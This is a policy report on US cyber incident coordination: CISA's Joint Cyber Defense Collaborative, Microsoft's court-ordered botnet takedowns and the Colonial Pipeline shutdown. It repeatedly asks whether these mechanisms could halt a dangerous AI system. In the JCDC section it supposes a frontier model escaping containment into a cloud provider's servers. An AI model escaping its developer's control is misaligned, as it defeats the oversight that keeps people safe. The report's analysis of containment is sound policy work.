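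These witnesses worked for JCDC's members and had reason to speak well of it. Miller-Osborn (2022), in *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*, called it "promising" and described the Log4j response as an example of its long-term potential. Others thought responders had mostly organized themselves. A week after the flaw became public, Seifried (2021), in *Keeping up with log4shell aka CVE-2021-44228 aka the log4j version 2*, credited two Twitter hashtags with helping to coordinate the worldwide response. The Cyber Safety Review Board's evidence partly supports him. Many of the people the Board interviewed had first heard of the flaw on social media, and unofficial accounts sometimes published information before CISA or the large companies did.

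Twitter and JCDC probably both helped. Twitter was faster and open to everyone, but a company would be unlikely to use it to post an unfinished analysis of an attack on its customers. JCDC gave companies a private place to share that kind of analysis.

Nobody knows how much damage JCDC prevented. The board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure by July 2022, and attackers had generally used the flaw less than many experts predicted. But no one had authoritative figures, since companies mostly didn't have to report attacks. Easterly had warned in January that CISA would probably not hear about many of them.

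Log4j was also a favorable case for voluntary coordination. Every participant was at risk, and companies that patched were protecting their own networks. No member had written the faulty code, so sharing information about it embarrassed nobody. The response took a lot of work. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on it, and some organizations disconnected machines until they could fix them. But CISA didn't have to persuade any company to give up a profitable product that endangered other people.

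### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

JCDC had little time to return to its planning work, because CISA began to prepare for cyberattacks on American companies as Russia massed troops around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22. CISA used JCDC to support "Shields Up", a campaign urging organizations to strengthen their defenses. Easterly counted this work and the Log4j response among the main achievements of JCDC's first year, according to *Easterly highlights first-year accomplishments of Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative effort* (Friedman, 2022).

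The preparations delayed the work JCDC was supposed to do before an emergency. In December 2022, sixteen months after the launch, CISA official Alaina Clark said that JCDC was only then starting on defense planning, which it had put on hold to respond to "immediate threats" (quoted in Friedman, 2022, *CISA moves into Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative planning phase*). Small teams that handle both planning and emergencies often have this problem, because planning is usually easier to postpone.

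JCDC has also handled smaller incidents, such as the July 2022 breach of the Albanian government's information agency. According to CISA's *JCDC Success Stories*, JCDC passed samples of the malicious software to member companies, which sent back their analysis. It also put Albanian officials in touch with Twitter and Discord so that the companies could remove material the hackers had posted. This was closer than the Log4j work to asking a company to stop something, but removing a few posts is a small burden for a social media company.

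### Complaints and CISA's replies

JCDC's critics have generally liked the idea but not how CISA ran it. Some were unsure what it was for. In February 2024 Jeff King, a senior technology official at the Treasury, said its remit was "still not fully clear to me as a decision maker", according to MeriTalk. He thought CISA was spread over too many projects, and he wanted it to act more and coordinate less.

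Participants also complained about how little they got back. That month several unnamed members told Politico that JCDC was badly managed, slow to act on their tips and short of technical experts. Jeff Spaeth, a security official at the Department of Veterans Affairs, said that when large vendors reported a problem to JCDC, the technical details sometimes took a while to reach his department. His colleague Amber Pearson wanted more advice on what to do next. Arkin had said at the Log4j hearing that when a briefing is highly classified, the person who attends can't tell the engineers who need to act on it.

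CISA's outside advisory committee looked into the members' complaints and in June 2024 voted unanimously for three changes, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. The committee wanted JCDC to focus on live and likely incidents instead of policy, publish clear membership criteria within 60 days, and build a roster of who can do what in an emergency. Easterly replied at the meeting that the program was succeeding in its underlying aim of understanding threats and reducing risk, but she conceded that the government had not always been responsive and useful to members. Clayton Romans, who ran JCDC, said it had been hard to get resources from the rest of CISA and from other agencies.

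Easterly accepted all three recommendations that October in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024* (2024). JCDC had opened new channels for urgent incidents and begun sending members a monthly summary of its work. It was building a database of members' skills and would test its arrangements in exercises. But four months after the vote, CISA was still studying how to select and group members. The Federation of American Scientists has since criticized the entry requirements as vague and apparently favoring established companies.

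Government auditors have looked mainly at the wider system around JCDC. HSToday reported that in 2023 the Homeland Security inspector general praised JCDC for improving collaboration but doubted that CISA could always detect and limit a major attack. The inspector general found that CISA had lacked enough staff, secure workspace and backup communications during the SolarWinds response. Backup communications are especially important for JCDC because it runs on Slack, and an attacker inside the network might read the messages or cut them off.

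A separate audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Needs to Improve Collaboration to Enhance Cyber Resiliency* (2024), examined CISA's work with water utilities and made three recommendations, all of which CISA accepted. One was to decide what information CISA should share with the sector and how often its divisions should coordinate their messages. DHS OIG lists it as still open.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, asked 14 federal agencies and seven other organizations about sharing threat information. GAO counted 11 sharing methods among the agencies and identified six challenges common to at least a third of the respondents. It told CISA to review whether this mix of methods was the best one and whether to retire some of them. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Homeland Security agreed and said CISA would work on the review with the White House's national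 cyber director.

Congress has never had a good measure of whether JCDC works. A 2024 bill proposed giving it a charter, performance measures and a 25-member advisory council, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2024). The bill was meant to organize the program better, and such a charter would clarify JCDC's purpose without obliging any member to act.

### The AI exercises and playbook

CISA has used JCDC to prepare for emergencies involving AI. It ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency without touching real systems. Companies, federal agencies and foreign partners took part, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The scenarios were cyber incidents involving "an AI-enabled system", including one that unfolded in several stages. CISA wanted to learn how companies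 would respond, what they could tell each other and the government, and where their plans fell short.

The lessons went into the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA released in January 2025. AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI tried out a draft in the second exercise, which CISA had scheduled for late September 2024. According to CISA, the playbook guides members through voluntarily sharing information about incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, explains how the law protects what they share, and sets out what CISA will do with it.

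Both projects are about sharing information. Participants in the exercises may well have discussed taking a hacked AI system offline, since that is a normal part of responding to an attack. But CISA's stated objectives for the exercises and purposes for the playbook don't include working out how to stop an AI system whose developer wants to keep it running.

A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, could use the playbook to tell CISA that its model had escaped containment and entered a cloud provider's servers. CISA could warn the cloud provider and other members, which could then block the model's accounts and search their own machines for it. This could limit the damage considerably. But if the developer kept the model running because an important customer was using it, JCDC could not force the developer to shut it down, and other members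 could only try to keep it out of their own systems.

### What is left of JCDC

JCDC has always had a small federal staff and relied on contractors for much of its daily work. On 25 July 2025 its main support contract, with ICF, expired after the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew it in time. JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. The secretary's office had begun to require its own approval for almost every contract in the department, and more than a thousand similar requests were reportedly waiting. CISA could keep the last 10 only through two-week extensions until the end of September.

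CISA replied that it was reviewing its contracts to eliminate waste and was "taking steps to avoid any operational impact", but it didn't say what the steps were.

The lost contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and kept up relations with more than 100 federal agencies. The Log4j response depended on similar work, because someone had to set up the calls and channels, invite the right people and turn their messages into advice. With so few federal employees in JCDC, CISA could probably still get the largest companies on a call on a Saturday afternoon, but it would find it much harder to keep up the work for the following three weeks.

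CISA as a whole has also shrunk. Its inspector general had already found it short of people before the Trump administration made deep staff cuts in 2025, and in October 2026 it was "still recovering from major workforce cuts" (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). The agency's new strategic plan promised deeper partnerships with companies. In November, its acting chief told senior leaders to consider a new list of priorities, including partnerships, in every decision (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). Both the plan and the list are statements of intent.

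JCDC's formal job is still to write joint defense plans, combine information from companies and agencies, and publish advice. But it now shares part of that job with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The administration announced Gold Eagle in July 2026, and it uses advanced AI, including Anthropic's Mythos model, to tell companies and agencies which threats to deal with first and how to fix them, according to S&P Global. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA has no visible part in the task force, so JCDC may not be the first place officials turn to in an AI emergency.

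### Companies organize themselves

In February 2026 nine infrastructure companies decided not to wait for the government and launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. The founders were AIG, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, JPMorgan Chase, Lumen, Mastercard, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. The alliance grew out of a group that had linked the energy, finance and telecommunications industries for over a decade. According to Utility Dive, the government's cuts to CISA and its abolition of CIPAC, the framework for private meetings with companies, helped prompt the change. HSToday's *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches* (2026) reported that another industry group, the Center for Cross-Sector Coordination, followed in April.

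The alliance wants to plan for what it calls a "polycrisis", such as a hurricane and a major cyberattack in the same week. Each industry has its own emergency plans, but the planners often assume that other industries will keep working. A bank needs electricity and telephone lines, and a power company needs telephone lines and a way to pay its suppliers. The alliance plans to map these dependencies and write a national emergency protocol, including who makes the key decisions. It is also helping CISA extend its incident-response playbooks across industries.

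A private group may be able to move faster than a federal agency, but Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, pointed out that such alliances lack the government's intelligence and the antitrust protection that companies once had in these meetings. Ben Flatgard, the alliance's chairman, said it needs the government's help to succeed. The alliance also can't speak for companies outside its membership. None of its nine founders is a frontier AI developer, so it could coordinate how banks, utilities and telephone companies protect themselves from a dangerous AI system, but the system's developer would still decide whether to shut it down.

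## How do Microsoft and the courts take down a botnet?

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal or state controls remotely. Criminals use the machines, usually without their owners' knowledge, to send spam, steal passwords, spread ransomware or flood websites with traffic. To take a botnet down, someone must gain control of web domains and servers that many companies administer, and some of those companies might ignore a request. Microsoft therefore sues the criminals to get a court order that the companies must obey. It has filed around 40 cases against cybercriminals and state hackers since 2008, according to its *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026).

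The method works because the infected computers in most botnets get their instructions from a command-and-control server. The malware finds this server by looking up a web domain or numerical address written into its code. If someone else takes over the domain or the server, the criminals can no longer reach the infected computers, although the malware stays on them.

### One takedown from start to finish

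Microsoft's case against Amadey and StealC in June 2026 shows the usual order of events. Criminals use Amadey to get into a computer and StealC to steal the passwords on it. Microsoft linked the two programs to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May.

A takedown begins with mapping the botnet's servers, which usually takes months. Analysts run captured copies of the malware on isolated machines, record every address it contacts and find out which company administers each one. They also have to find the backup servers, because a botnet that keeps one working server can send its computers a new list of addresses. Microsoft had been tracking Amadey with several security firms while Europol and police in Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark investigated StealC. When they combined their data, they found that the two programs, written by different criminals, relied on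 the same servers. Microsoft's investigators examined the code with AI tools, which the company says cut hours or days of work to minutes.

On 10 June Microsoft filed a complaint in the federal court in Miami against five "John Does", the name American courts use for unidentified defendants. The docket on Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) page shows that the company also asked the judge to seal the case, so that the defendants would not read about it and move their servers. It requested a temporary restraining order and permission to serve the defendants electronically, since it had no street address for them.

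The judge granted the restraining order the next day, without hearing from the defendants. Federal rules allow this only if the plaintiff shows that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side could be heard, and its lawyers explain why they gave no notice. In botnet cases, the reason is that operators who were warned could move to new servers within hours. Such an order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it.

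Microsoft then serves the order on the companies that can carry it out. A *registry* keeps the master list for a family of domains, such as all those ending in .com, and a *registrar* sells individual domain names. The order typically requires registries and registrars to transfer the domains it names to Microsoft or disable them, and to block further changes without the court's permission. Hosting firms, which rent out servers, may have to disconnect machines and preserve their contents as evidence.

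The companies try to act at the same moment, since a delay at one of them would give the criminals time to regroup. Some of them act voluntarily. In the June case, Microsoft used "a mix of court orders, domain seizures, registrations, and provider notifications", according to Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026). In a notification, Microsoft tells a hosting firm what is on its server and expects the firm to enforce its own rules, though the firm is not compelled to act. Microsoft can also register unused backup domains before the criminals do.

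Once a registry changes a domain's record, infected computers that look for their old server instead reach a Microsoft server, known as a *sinkhole*. The sinkhole logs the address of every machine that connects and sends it no criminal instructions. Microsoft passes the addresses to internet providers, which can match them to customers and tell those customers how to clean their computers. By the time it announced the case on 24 June, Microsoft had identified more than 18,000 victim computers and cut off the criminals' control of them.

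The defendants got notice the same day, through the web page that carries the court papers. They had 21 days to answer or risk losing by default. The judge modified the restraining order on 25 June and replaced it on 7 July with a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends.

Criminals often set up new servers after a takedown, and Microsoft may then need another court order. In some cases the court appoints a monitor who can approve the seizure of new domains without a full hearing. From 2016 until March 2025, one monitor oversaw Microsoft's case against the Russian state hackers it calls Forest Blizzard, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*.

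### Why a software company can bring the case

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes hacking a crime and also lets a person or company that suffers damage or loss from a break-in sue for compensation and a court order to stop the intrusion. The loss usually has to total at least $5,000 within a year. Microsoft can easily reach that figure by counting what it spends investigating infections and helping customers.

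Microsoft's trademark claim concerns a different injury, the deception of its customers. Malware may change how Windows behaves while the screen still shows Microsoft's name and logo, so customers may blame Microsoft for problems that criminals caused. Criminals also put the logo on fake emails and login pages. Federal trademark law lets a brand's owner ask a court to stop this.

The oldest claim is trespass to chattels, the common-law wrong of interfering with someone else's movable property. Microsoft applies it to its own servers and, more debatably, to its customers' computers and the Windows software it licenses to them. Microsoft brought all three claims in a 2020 phishing case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* (2020).

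In the Amadey and StealC case, Microsoft also used racketeering law, which Congress wrote for organized crime. This let Microsoft treat the developers of separate programs as members of one conspiracy and pursue them together. In 2025, Google combined racketeering and computer fraud claims against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices, according to the federal court's *Preliminary Injunction Order*.

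None of these claims is against the registries, so the court needs a separate legal basis for giving them orders. An injunction normally binds the defendants, their agents and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. For innocent third parties, Microsoft relies on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their other orders effective. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that courts could use the act to require a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed, partly because the help was easy to give and the company was not far removed from the crime. Changing a domain record is similarly easy for a registry.

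### The Justice Department's warrants

Prosecutors can seize the same infrastructure with a warrant if they persuade a judge that it is probably evidence of a crime or a tool for committing one. They often do this while a company pursues a civil order. When Microsoft and its partners acted against the Lumma password-stealing service in May 2025, the Justice Department used two warrants to seize five domains that criminals used to run the service, while Microsoft's civil order covered about 2,300 others.

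Warrants can also let federal agents change files on victims' computers. In January and February 2021, hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organizations use. On each machine they left a *web shell*, a small file that let them return and issue commands. Microsoft's later fix closed the flaws but did not remove the web shells. The FBI and CISA published advice on 10 March, but hundreds of web shells remained on American servers at the end of the month, according to an FBI notice.

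On 13 April the FBI removed many of the web shells itself. Under a warrant from a federal court in Texas, agents sent a command through each web shell that made the server copy the file for evidence and then delete it. A 2016 rule change allows judges to approve remote searches across many court districts in such cases. PubKGroup reported that the servers' owners had not agreed to the operation and did not know about it in advance. The FBI tried to notify them afterwards. The Justice Department warned that owners might still have to patch the software and remove hackers from the rest of their networks.

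The operation came nearly five weeks after the joint advice. It shows that when owners fail to act, a court can authorize officials to act in their place. But the owners lost almost nothing, since nobody wanted to keep the web shells. The FBI did not switch off the email servers, and some owners might well have resisted if it had.

The government still uses this approach. In November 2026, federal authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized American domains connected to it, according to *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026). Officials blamed Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States.

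The most important takedown of 2026 was probably the one against four botnets called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had taken over more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and home routers, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operators rented out the botnets for attacks that flood a target with traffic, and some attacks reached a record 30 terabits per second. On 19 March, Defense Department investigators used warrants to seize domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure in the United States, while Canadian and German police pursued the operators.

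Even with warrants, officials depended on voluntary help. The Justice Department thanked about twenty companies and research groups, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Google. One of them, the network company Akamai, said its involvement began in late 2025, so preparation took at least two and a half months.

### How long the botnets stay down

Takedowns have had very different results. Some destroyed a botnet for good, while others interrupted the criminals' business for a few weeks.

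| Takedown | Preparation | What investigators seized or disabled | Share disabled | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, February 2010 | Months | 277 domains | Most infected computers lost contact | None on its old scale; a related botnet appeared within a year |
| Rustock, March 2011 | Months, including five weeks in court | Servers at five hosting firms | Effectively all of it | None |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | Years of tracking | 120 servers | 94% of known servers | Active within weeks, widespread by early 2021 |
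| Lumma, May 2025 | At least two months | About 2,300 domains | No figure published | About two months |
| Aisuru and three others, March 2026 | At least two and a half months | Domains and virtual servers | No figure published | Unclear; a rival botnet appeared at once |
| Amadey and StealC, June 2026 | Tracking time not published; two weeks in court | More than 200 control servers and addresses | No overall figure; over 18,000 computers freed | No figure published |

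Microsoft's first case of this kind was against Waledac, a botnet of hundreds of thousands of infected computers that sent spam. All 277 domains in the court's order ended in .com, so a single American registry, VeriSign, could cut them off. The infected computers could also pass instructions directly to one another, so researchers working with Microsoft had to disrupt those links separately. Microsoft said within days that most of the computers had lost contact with their controllers. But the anti-spam group Spamhaus estimated that Waledac had sent less than 1% of the world's spam, so few people would have noticed a difference. By the end of 2010, a botnet called Kelihos had appeared that shared much of Waledac's code.

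Rustock was a far bigger target, sending more than 30 billion spam emails a day at its peak, up to 40% of the world's total, according to Microsoft. Its malware contained the numerical addresses of particular servers, so seizing domains would not have been enough. Microsoft therefore asked for permission to take the servers. On 16 March 2011, its staff and U.S. marshals went to hosting firms in seven American cities and removed or disconnected them. The spam stopped that day and Rustock never returned. Microsoft counted about 1.6 million infected addresses in late March and about 700,000 in June, as owners and internet providers cleaned computers or replaced them.

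*Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) reported that TrickBot controlled more than a million computers and that officials feared criminals would use it to spread ransomware during the 2020 presidential election. According to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), the company identified 69 of the botnet's core servers and disabled 62 of them. The operators then tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those, bringing the total to 120 of 128 servers, or 94%.

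This was a share of the servers Microsoft knew about, not of the infected computers. SecurityWeek reported that the operators at first seemed largely unaffected and that the action isolated only a small percentage of the infected machines. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* (2020) reports that a Pentagon hacking unit was also attacking TrickBot at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which operation caused which losses. On 28 October federal agencies warned hospitals that criminals were using TrickBot to prepare ransomware attacks. By early 2021 TrickBot was again among the world's most common malware, and its operators did not shut it down until February 2022.

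Microsoft, though, had the narrower aim of keeping TrickBot's operators busy until election day on 3 November, and the evidence suggests that it succeeded. The operators spent much of October rebuilding and turned to a rival gang for help spreading their software. No ransomware attack stopped the vote, although nobody knows whether TrickBot's operators had planned one.

Lumma recovered faster than its opponents had hoped. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports that the company found 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months to 16 May 2025. Microsoft filed its case on 13 May and announced the takedown eight days later. European and Japanese authorities helped suspend servers in their own countries, but the main server was outside the investigators' legal reach. Lumma's developer claimed that investigators had broken into that server remotely and erased its disks twice,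 and that the group had then regained access.

The security company Trend Micro saw new Lumma infrastructure within weeks. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025) reports that the number of customer accounts Lumma targeted dipped only slightly in May and returned to its usual level in June and July. The group had also moved many of its domains from Cloudflare, an American company, to providers in Russia, which were less likely to obey an American court or answer a request from Microsoft.

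Later that year someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro reported that Lumma's activity declined markedly afterwards, as many customers moved to rival services, including StealC. So exposing the people may have hurt Lumma more than seizing 2,300 domains did. But activity rose again from the week of 20 October. Eight months later, StealC was a target of Microsoft's case in Miami.

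The early results from 2026 are mixed. The 18,000 computers freed from Amadey and StealC are about an eighth of the 140,000 infections Microsoft had counted in May, although the two counts cover different periods and the number of freed computers was still growing. After the seizures in the March operation, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on 20 May on suspicion of running KimWolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). But FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) reports that a new botnet had already appeared by the time the authorities announced the March takedown. Millions of poorly protected cameras and routers were still available for another criminal to infect.

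A botnet's design affects how well a court order works. Rustock depended on a few servers that American marshals could seize. Other botnets generate new domain names every day, but Microsoft can work out the formula and predict the names. In March 2020 it predicted more than six million future domains for the Necurs botnet and arranged to have them blocked across 35 countries. A peer-to-peer botnet, in which infected computers pass instructions to one another, may have no central server to seize. That design kept the Russia-based Sality botnet running for 23 years until authorities and security experts took it down in 2026, according to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026).

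### The seizure that cut off ordinary users

In June 2014 Microsoft used the same procedure against No-IP, a legitimate service run by a Nevada company called Vitalwerks, and millions of addresses belonging to innocent users stopped working. Most home internet connections have a numerical address that changes occasionally. No-IP gives users a fixed name that always leads to the current address, so they can check a security camera while traveling or connect to a computer at the office. Criminals used these names to move their servers without losing contact with infected machines.

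Microsoft was pursuing two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, which its software had detected more than 7.4 million times in a year. It told a federal court in Nevada that No-IP had failed to stop criminals from abusing its domains, and asked for control of them. The judge granted the request without hearing from Vitalwerks, the company behind No-IP, and Microsoft took control of 23 domains on 30 June.

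Microsoft planned to keep legitimate users online by examining each request, sending those for malicious names to a sinkhole and letting the rest through. It had done this in 2012 with a Chinese service called 3322.org, where it blocked 609 million connections in 16 days. But No-IP's traffic overwhelmed Microsoft's servers. Vitalwerks said about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had fixed the problem the next morning, but Vitalwerks said many customers were still offline.

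Vitalwerks also said that it had an abuse team and that Microsoft had never asked it to block the malicious names. Microsoft returned the domains within days and settled the case on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals and expressed regret to the customers. Vitalwerks then disabled the malicious names, which it might have done in June if asked. Microsoft's published history of its cases describes the malware and the 23 domains but mentions neither No-IP nor the outage.

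Microsoft had also drawn criticism in 2013 for harming innocent third parties when it took down a botnet called Citadel, according to the law firm Buchalter (2026). A Swiss researcher complained that Microsoft had seized more than 300 domains he had already taken from the criminals and was using to warn victims.

### One-sided hearings

No-IP's experience supports the main legal objection to these cases, that the judge hears only from the plaintiff. In a 2021 Lawfare article, Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti argued that Microsoft's use of restraining orders and injunctions was procedurally unfair and escaped effective judicial review. The criminals almost never come to court, so Microsoft usually wins by default and nobody appeals. A judge in the next case may then have little to consult except earlier uncontested orders. Lubin and Marinotti opposed a bill that would have let federal law enforcement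 use similar methods because they thought it would entrench these problems.

A manager in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit and a technology litigator replied in Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* that injunctions suit the problem because a court can fit them to the facts and to new technology, while damages would do little to stop the harm. To collect damages from an unnamed defendant, someone would still have to find him. The rules also give absent defendants some protection, since the first order expires quickly and the plaintiff must normally post security to cover the cost of a mistake.

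This answer is good when the defendants are anonymous criminals who would flee if warned, but much weaker for a company like Vitalwerks, which had an office in Nevada, a known owner and no reason to run. A judge could require Microsoft to talk to such a company confidentially before seizing its domains. The judge could also appoint an independent engineer to check whether the plaintiff's servers can handle the traffic, since neither side's lawyers are likely to know.

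### Private policing

Another objection is that a company is doing the government's job. Eichensehr (2017) argued in *Public-Private Cybersecurity* that the United States had "backed into" a system in which private firms play a quasi-governmental role, with botnet takedowns as one of her main examples. When the police search a house, constitutional limits apply to them and voters can punish the officials who direct them, whereas Microsoft answers mainly to its shareholders and customers. Eichensehr called for safeguards, suited to each kind of case, to protect values such as accountability, rather than for an end to private action.

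Companies also choose targets that matter to them. The Carnegie Endowment found that their first concern is the safety of their users and the reputation of their brand. If a botnet infects cheap cameras made by a dozen obscure manufacturers, there may be no company with an obvious reason to act against it. CSIS's *Civil Takedowns* calls this a public goods problem. The benefits of a takedown spread across society, but one company pays the legal and technical costs, so takedowns remain rare and only a few rich firms attempt them. CSIS also thinks that courts and companies are improvising with laws that were not designed for takedowns.

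Private lawsuits may interfere with foreign policy too. Microsoft has seized domains from hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and American intelligence agencies may have been watching some of the same servers.

Defenders of the practice can point out that a judge has to approve each order, which is more supervision than a company gets when it closes a customer's account. Government agencies also take part in many of the cases, so they can raise conflicts. And Microsoft can see infections on Windows computers that the FBI can't. If Microsoft stopped suing, some botnets would probably run longer, because the government would have to map them itself. A fair compromise would keep the private suits but require companies to report afterwards what they seized, whom they cut off by mistake and how quickly the criminals returned.

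### Temporary results

Lumma recovered in two months, which raises doubts about whether takedowns are worth the trouble. Microsoft argues that they raise the criminals' costs. New servers take time to set up, customers lose confidence in a service that keeps failing, and each disruption frees some infected computers. Microsoft also now treats a takedown as the start of a longer campaign. During the TrickBot operation, its staff could find a new server, identify the host, choose a legal route and disable the machine in less than three hours. One hosting firm acted within six minutes of Microsoft's call.

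Arrests can make the effect of a takedown last longer. Nigerian police made arrests in December 2025 after Microsoft seized 338 domains from RaccoonO365, a phishing service, and an Egyptian court imprisoned members of another group in February 2026. But many operators live in countries that won't arrest them for attacking Americans.

Whether a temporary disruption is enough depends on its purpose. A few weeks of disruption were useful before the 2020 election, but they are less useful against a password-stealing business that can make up its losses over the summer. The published evidence is also biased, because Microsoft reports the domains it seized more carefully than the number of attacks it prevented.

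### Why the companies comply

The court stage is fast because it follows long preparation. In the Miami case, the judge acted within a day because Microsoft had already mapped the servers, listed the companies that controlled them and drafted several of the orders it wanted. The three-hour responses against TrickBot also relied on years of tracking. In an emergency involving an unfamiliar system, investigators would have to do much of that work while the damage was spreading.

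It also helped that everyone with power over the outcome of the takedowns wanted roughly the same thing. Botnets attack Microsoft's customers, so its interest matched the government's and nobody had to persuade it to sue. This was true even when criminals exploited one of Microsoft's own products. In a case from May 2026, the defendants had created more than 580 fraudulent accounts to get certificates that made malware look trustworthy, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026). Microsoft could shut those accounts without losing any honest customers.

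The registries and hosting firms had little to lose. A .com domain brings its registry about ten dollars a year, changing its record takes minutes, and the court order protects the registry if the customer complains. No-IP had far more to lose, because Microsoft had taken the domains its whole business depended on. No-IP immediately objected in public and got the domains back within days.

The order compelled companies that might have refused to help, but only those within the court's jurisdiction. Lumma's move to Russian hosting shows how quickly an operation can get outside it.

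Microsoft has already used this method to protect an AI service from outsiders. In December 2024 it obtained a court order to seize domains through which a group used stolen credentials to sell access to Microsoft's AI models. A case against a frontier AI developer would be very different. If the developer ran a dangerous model in its own data center, there might be no registry or hosting firm that could disconnect it at little cost. The order would have to bind the developer itself, which would send lawyers to the hearing and might have billions of dollars at stake.

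## Why did Colonial Pipeline shut itself down?

Colonial Pipeline shut itself down on 7 May 2021 because criminals had locked some of its business computers, and its staff feared the attack would spread to the computers running the pipeline. No court, agency or official had ordered or requested the shutdown. The company runs the country's largest pipeline for refined fuel, from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor. When the pipeline stopped, much of the East Coast ran short of gasoline.

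### The morning of 7 May

An employee found a ransom note on a business computer just before 5:00 on Friday morning, according to Senate testimony a month later by Joseph Blount, then the company's chief executive (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). The note came from DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia. The employee told the operations supervisor in the control center, who ordered the whole pipeline shut down.

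The supervisor did not need Blount's permission. Everyone at Colonial, including field operators, had "stop work authority", which let them halt operations if they believed the system was unsafe. The rule came from ordinary industrial safety rather than cybersecurity. Blount told senators that the company trained people to respond to any threat, even an extension cord somebody might trip over, according to the hearing record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

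Employees began closing the lines at about 5:55. By 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles were shut, including about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The shutdown took about fifteen minutes, and the whole response took about an hour and a quarter from the discovery of the note. Blount did not say how much of the first hour was spent deciding and how much preparing. Colonial had never had its entire system down at once before, except for a couple of hours around the turn of the millennium, when people feared that computers would misread the date.

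When Colonial's staff shut down the pipeline, they had a ransom note saying that DarkSide had encrypted the company's files and copied some of them, but they didn't know how the hackers had got in or how far they had gone. They also couldn't rule out a physical attack. Over the following days, employees drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the pipeline, over five times its length, and the company increased its surveillance flights.

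Colonial later concluded that the hackers had probably come in through an old remote-access account that nobody was supposed to be using. The account required a password but no second proof of identity, such as a code from a separate device. Blount said the company's security tests had missed the account.

### The business network and the control system

Like most industrial companies, Colonial had two kinds of computer network. The business network, often called *information technology* or IT, handled tasks such as email, accounts and shared files. The control system, called *operational technology* or OT, measured the pressure and flow of the fuel, opened valves and ran pumps. DarkSide's ransom note appeared on the business network.

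Companies try to keep the two apart but rarely manage it completely, because office staff need to know how much fuel each customer has received. Malicious software can sometimes cross the same connection, which is much more dangerous than having office files locked. Operators might miss a leak because they can't see the pressure in a line, or a hacker might cause a leak by taking control of the pumps and valves.

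By June, investigators from the security firm Mandiant had found no evidence that DarkSide had reached the control system. Blount also said the group did not usually attack such systems. But the control-room supervisor did not have Mandiant's findings at 5:00 a.m. In Blount's view, even a one percent chance that the control system was infected justified stopping the pipeline.

That is a reasonable standard when a mistake could spill fuel into a river or start a fire. It also meant a gang that had apparently accessed only office computers could stop nearly half of the East Coast's fuel supply.

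### Was it about billing?

CNN reported a few days after the attack that Colonial had shut down the pipeline because its billing system was compromised. People briefed on the matter said the company worried that it couldn't work out how much to charge customers. If so, Colonial stopped a safe pipeline mainly because it might not get paid.

Blount's account fits the first hour better. The supervisor acted shortly after hearing about the note, and Blount testified that the company needed days to learn which systems the hackers had damaged. With so little information, the supervisor would more naturally worry about the pumps than about billing. The stop-work rule also covered safety rather than revenue.

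Billing could still help explain why the pipeline stayed shut. Blount told the Senate committee that Colonial spent the first week restoring "critical systems that we needed on the IT side" before it could restart safely. Colonial does not own the gasoline, diesel and jet fuel it carries from 29 refineries to many customers through shared lines, so it probably needs its business records to track whose fuel is where as well as to send bills. "Billing" may have been a loose name for the loss of both functions.

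On the other hand, seven of Colonial's finance systems were still down in the week of the hearing, nearly four weeks after the pipeline restarted. The company could evidently move fuel without them, but Blount did not say whether they included billing, and no senator asked him about the billing reports. Blount also had good reason to prefer the safety explanation, since the public was more likely to forgive it.

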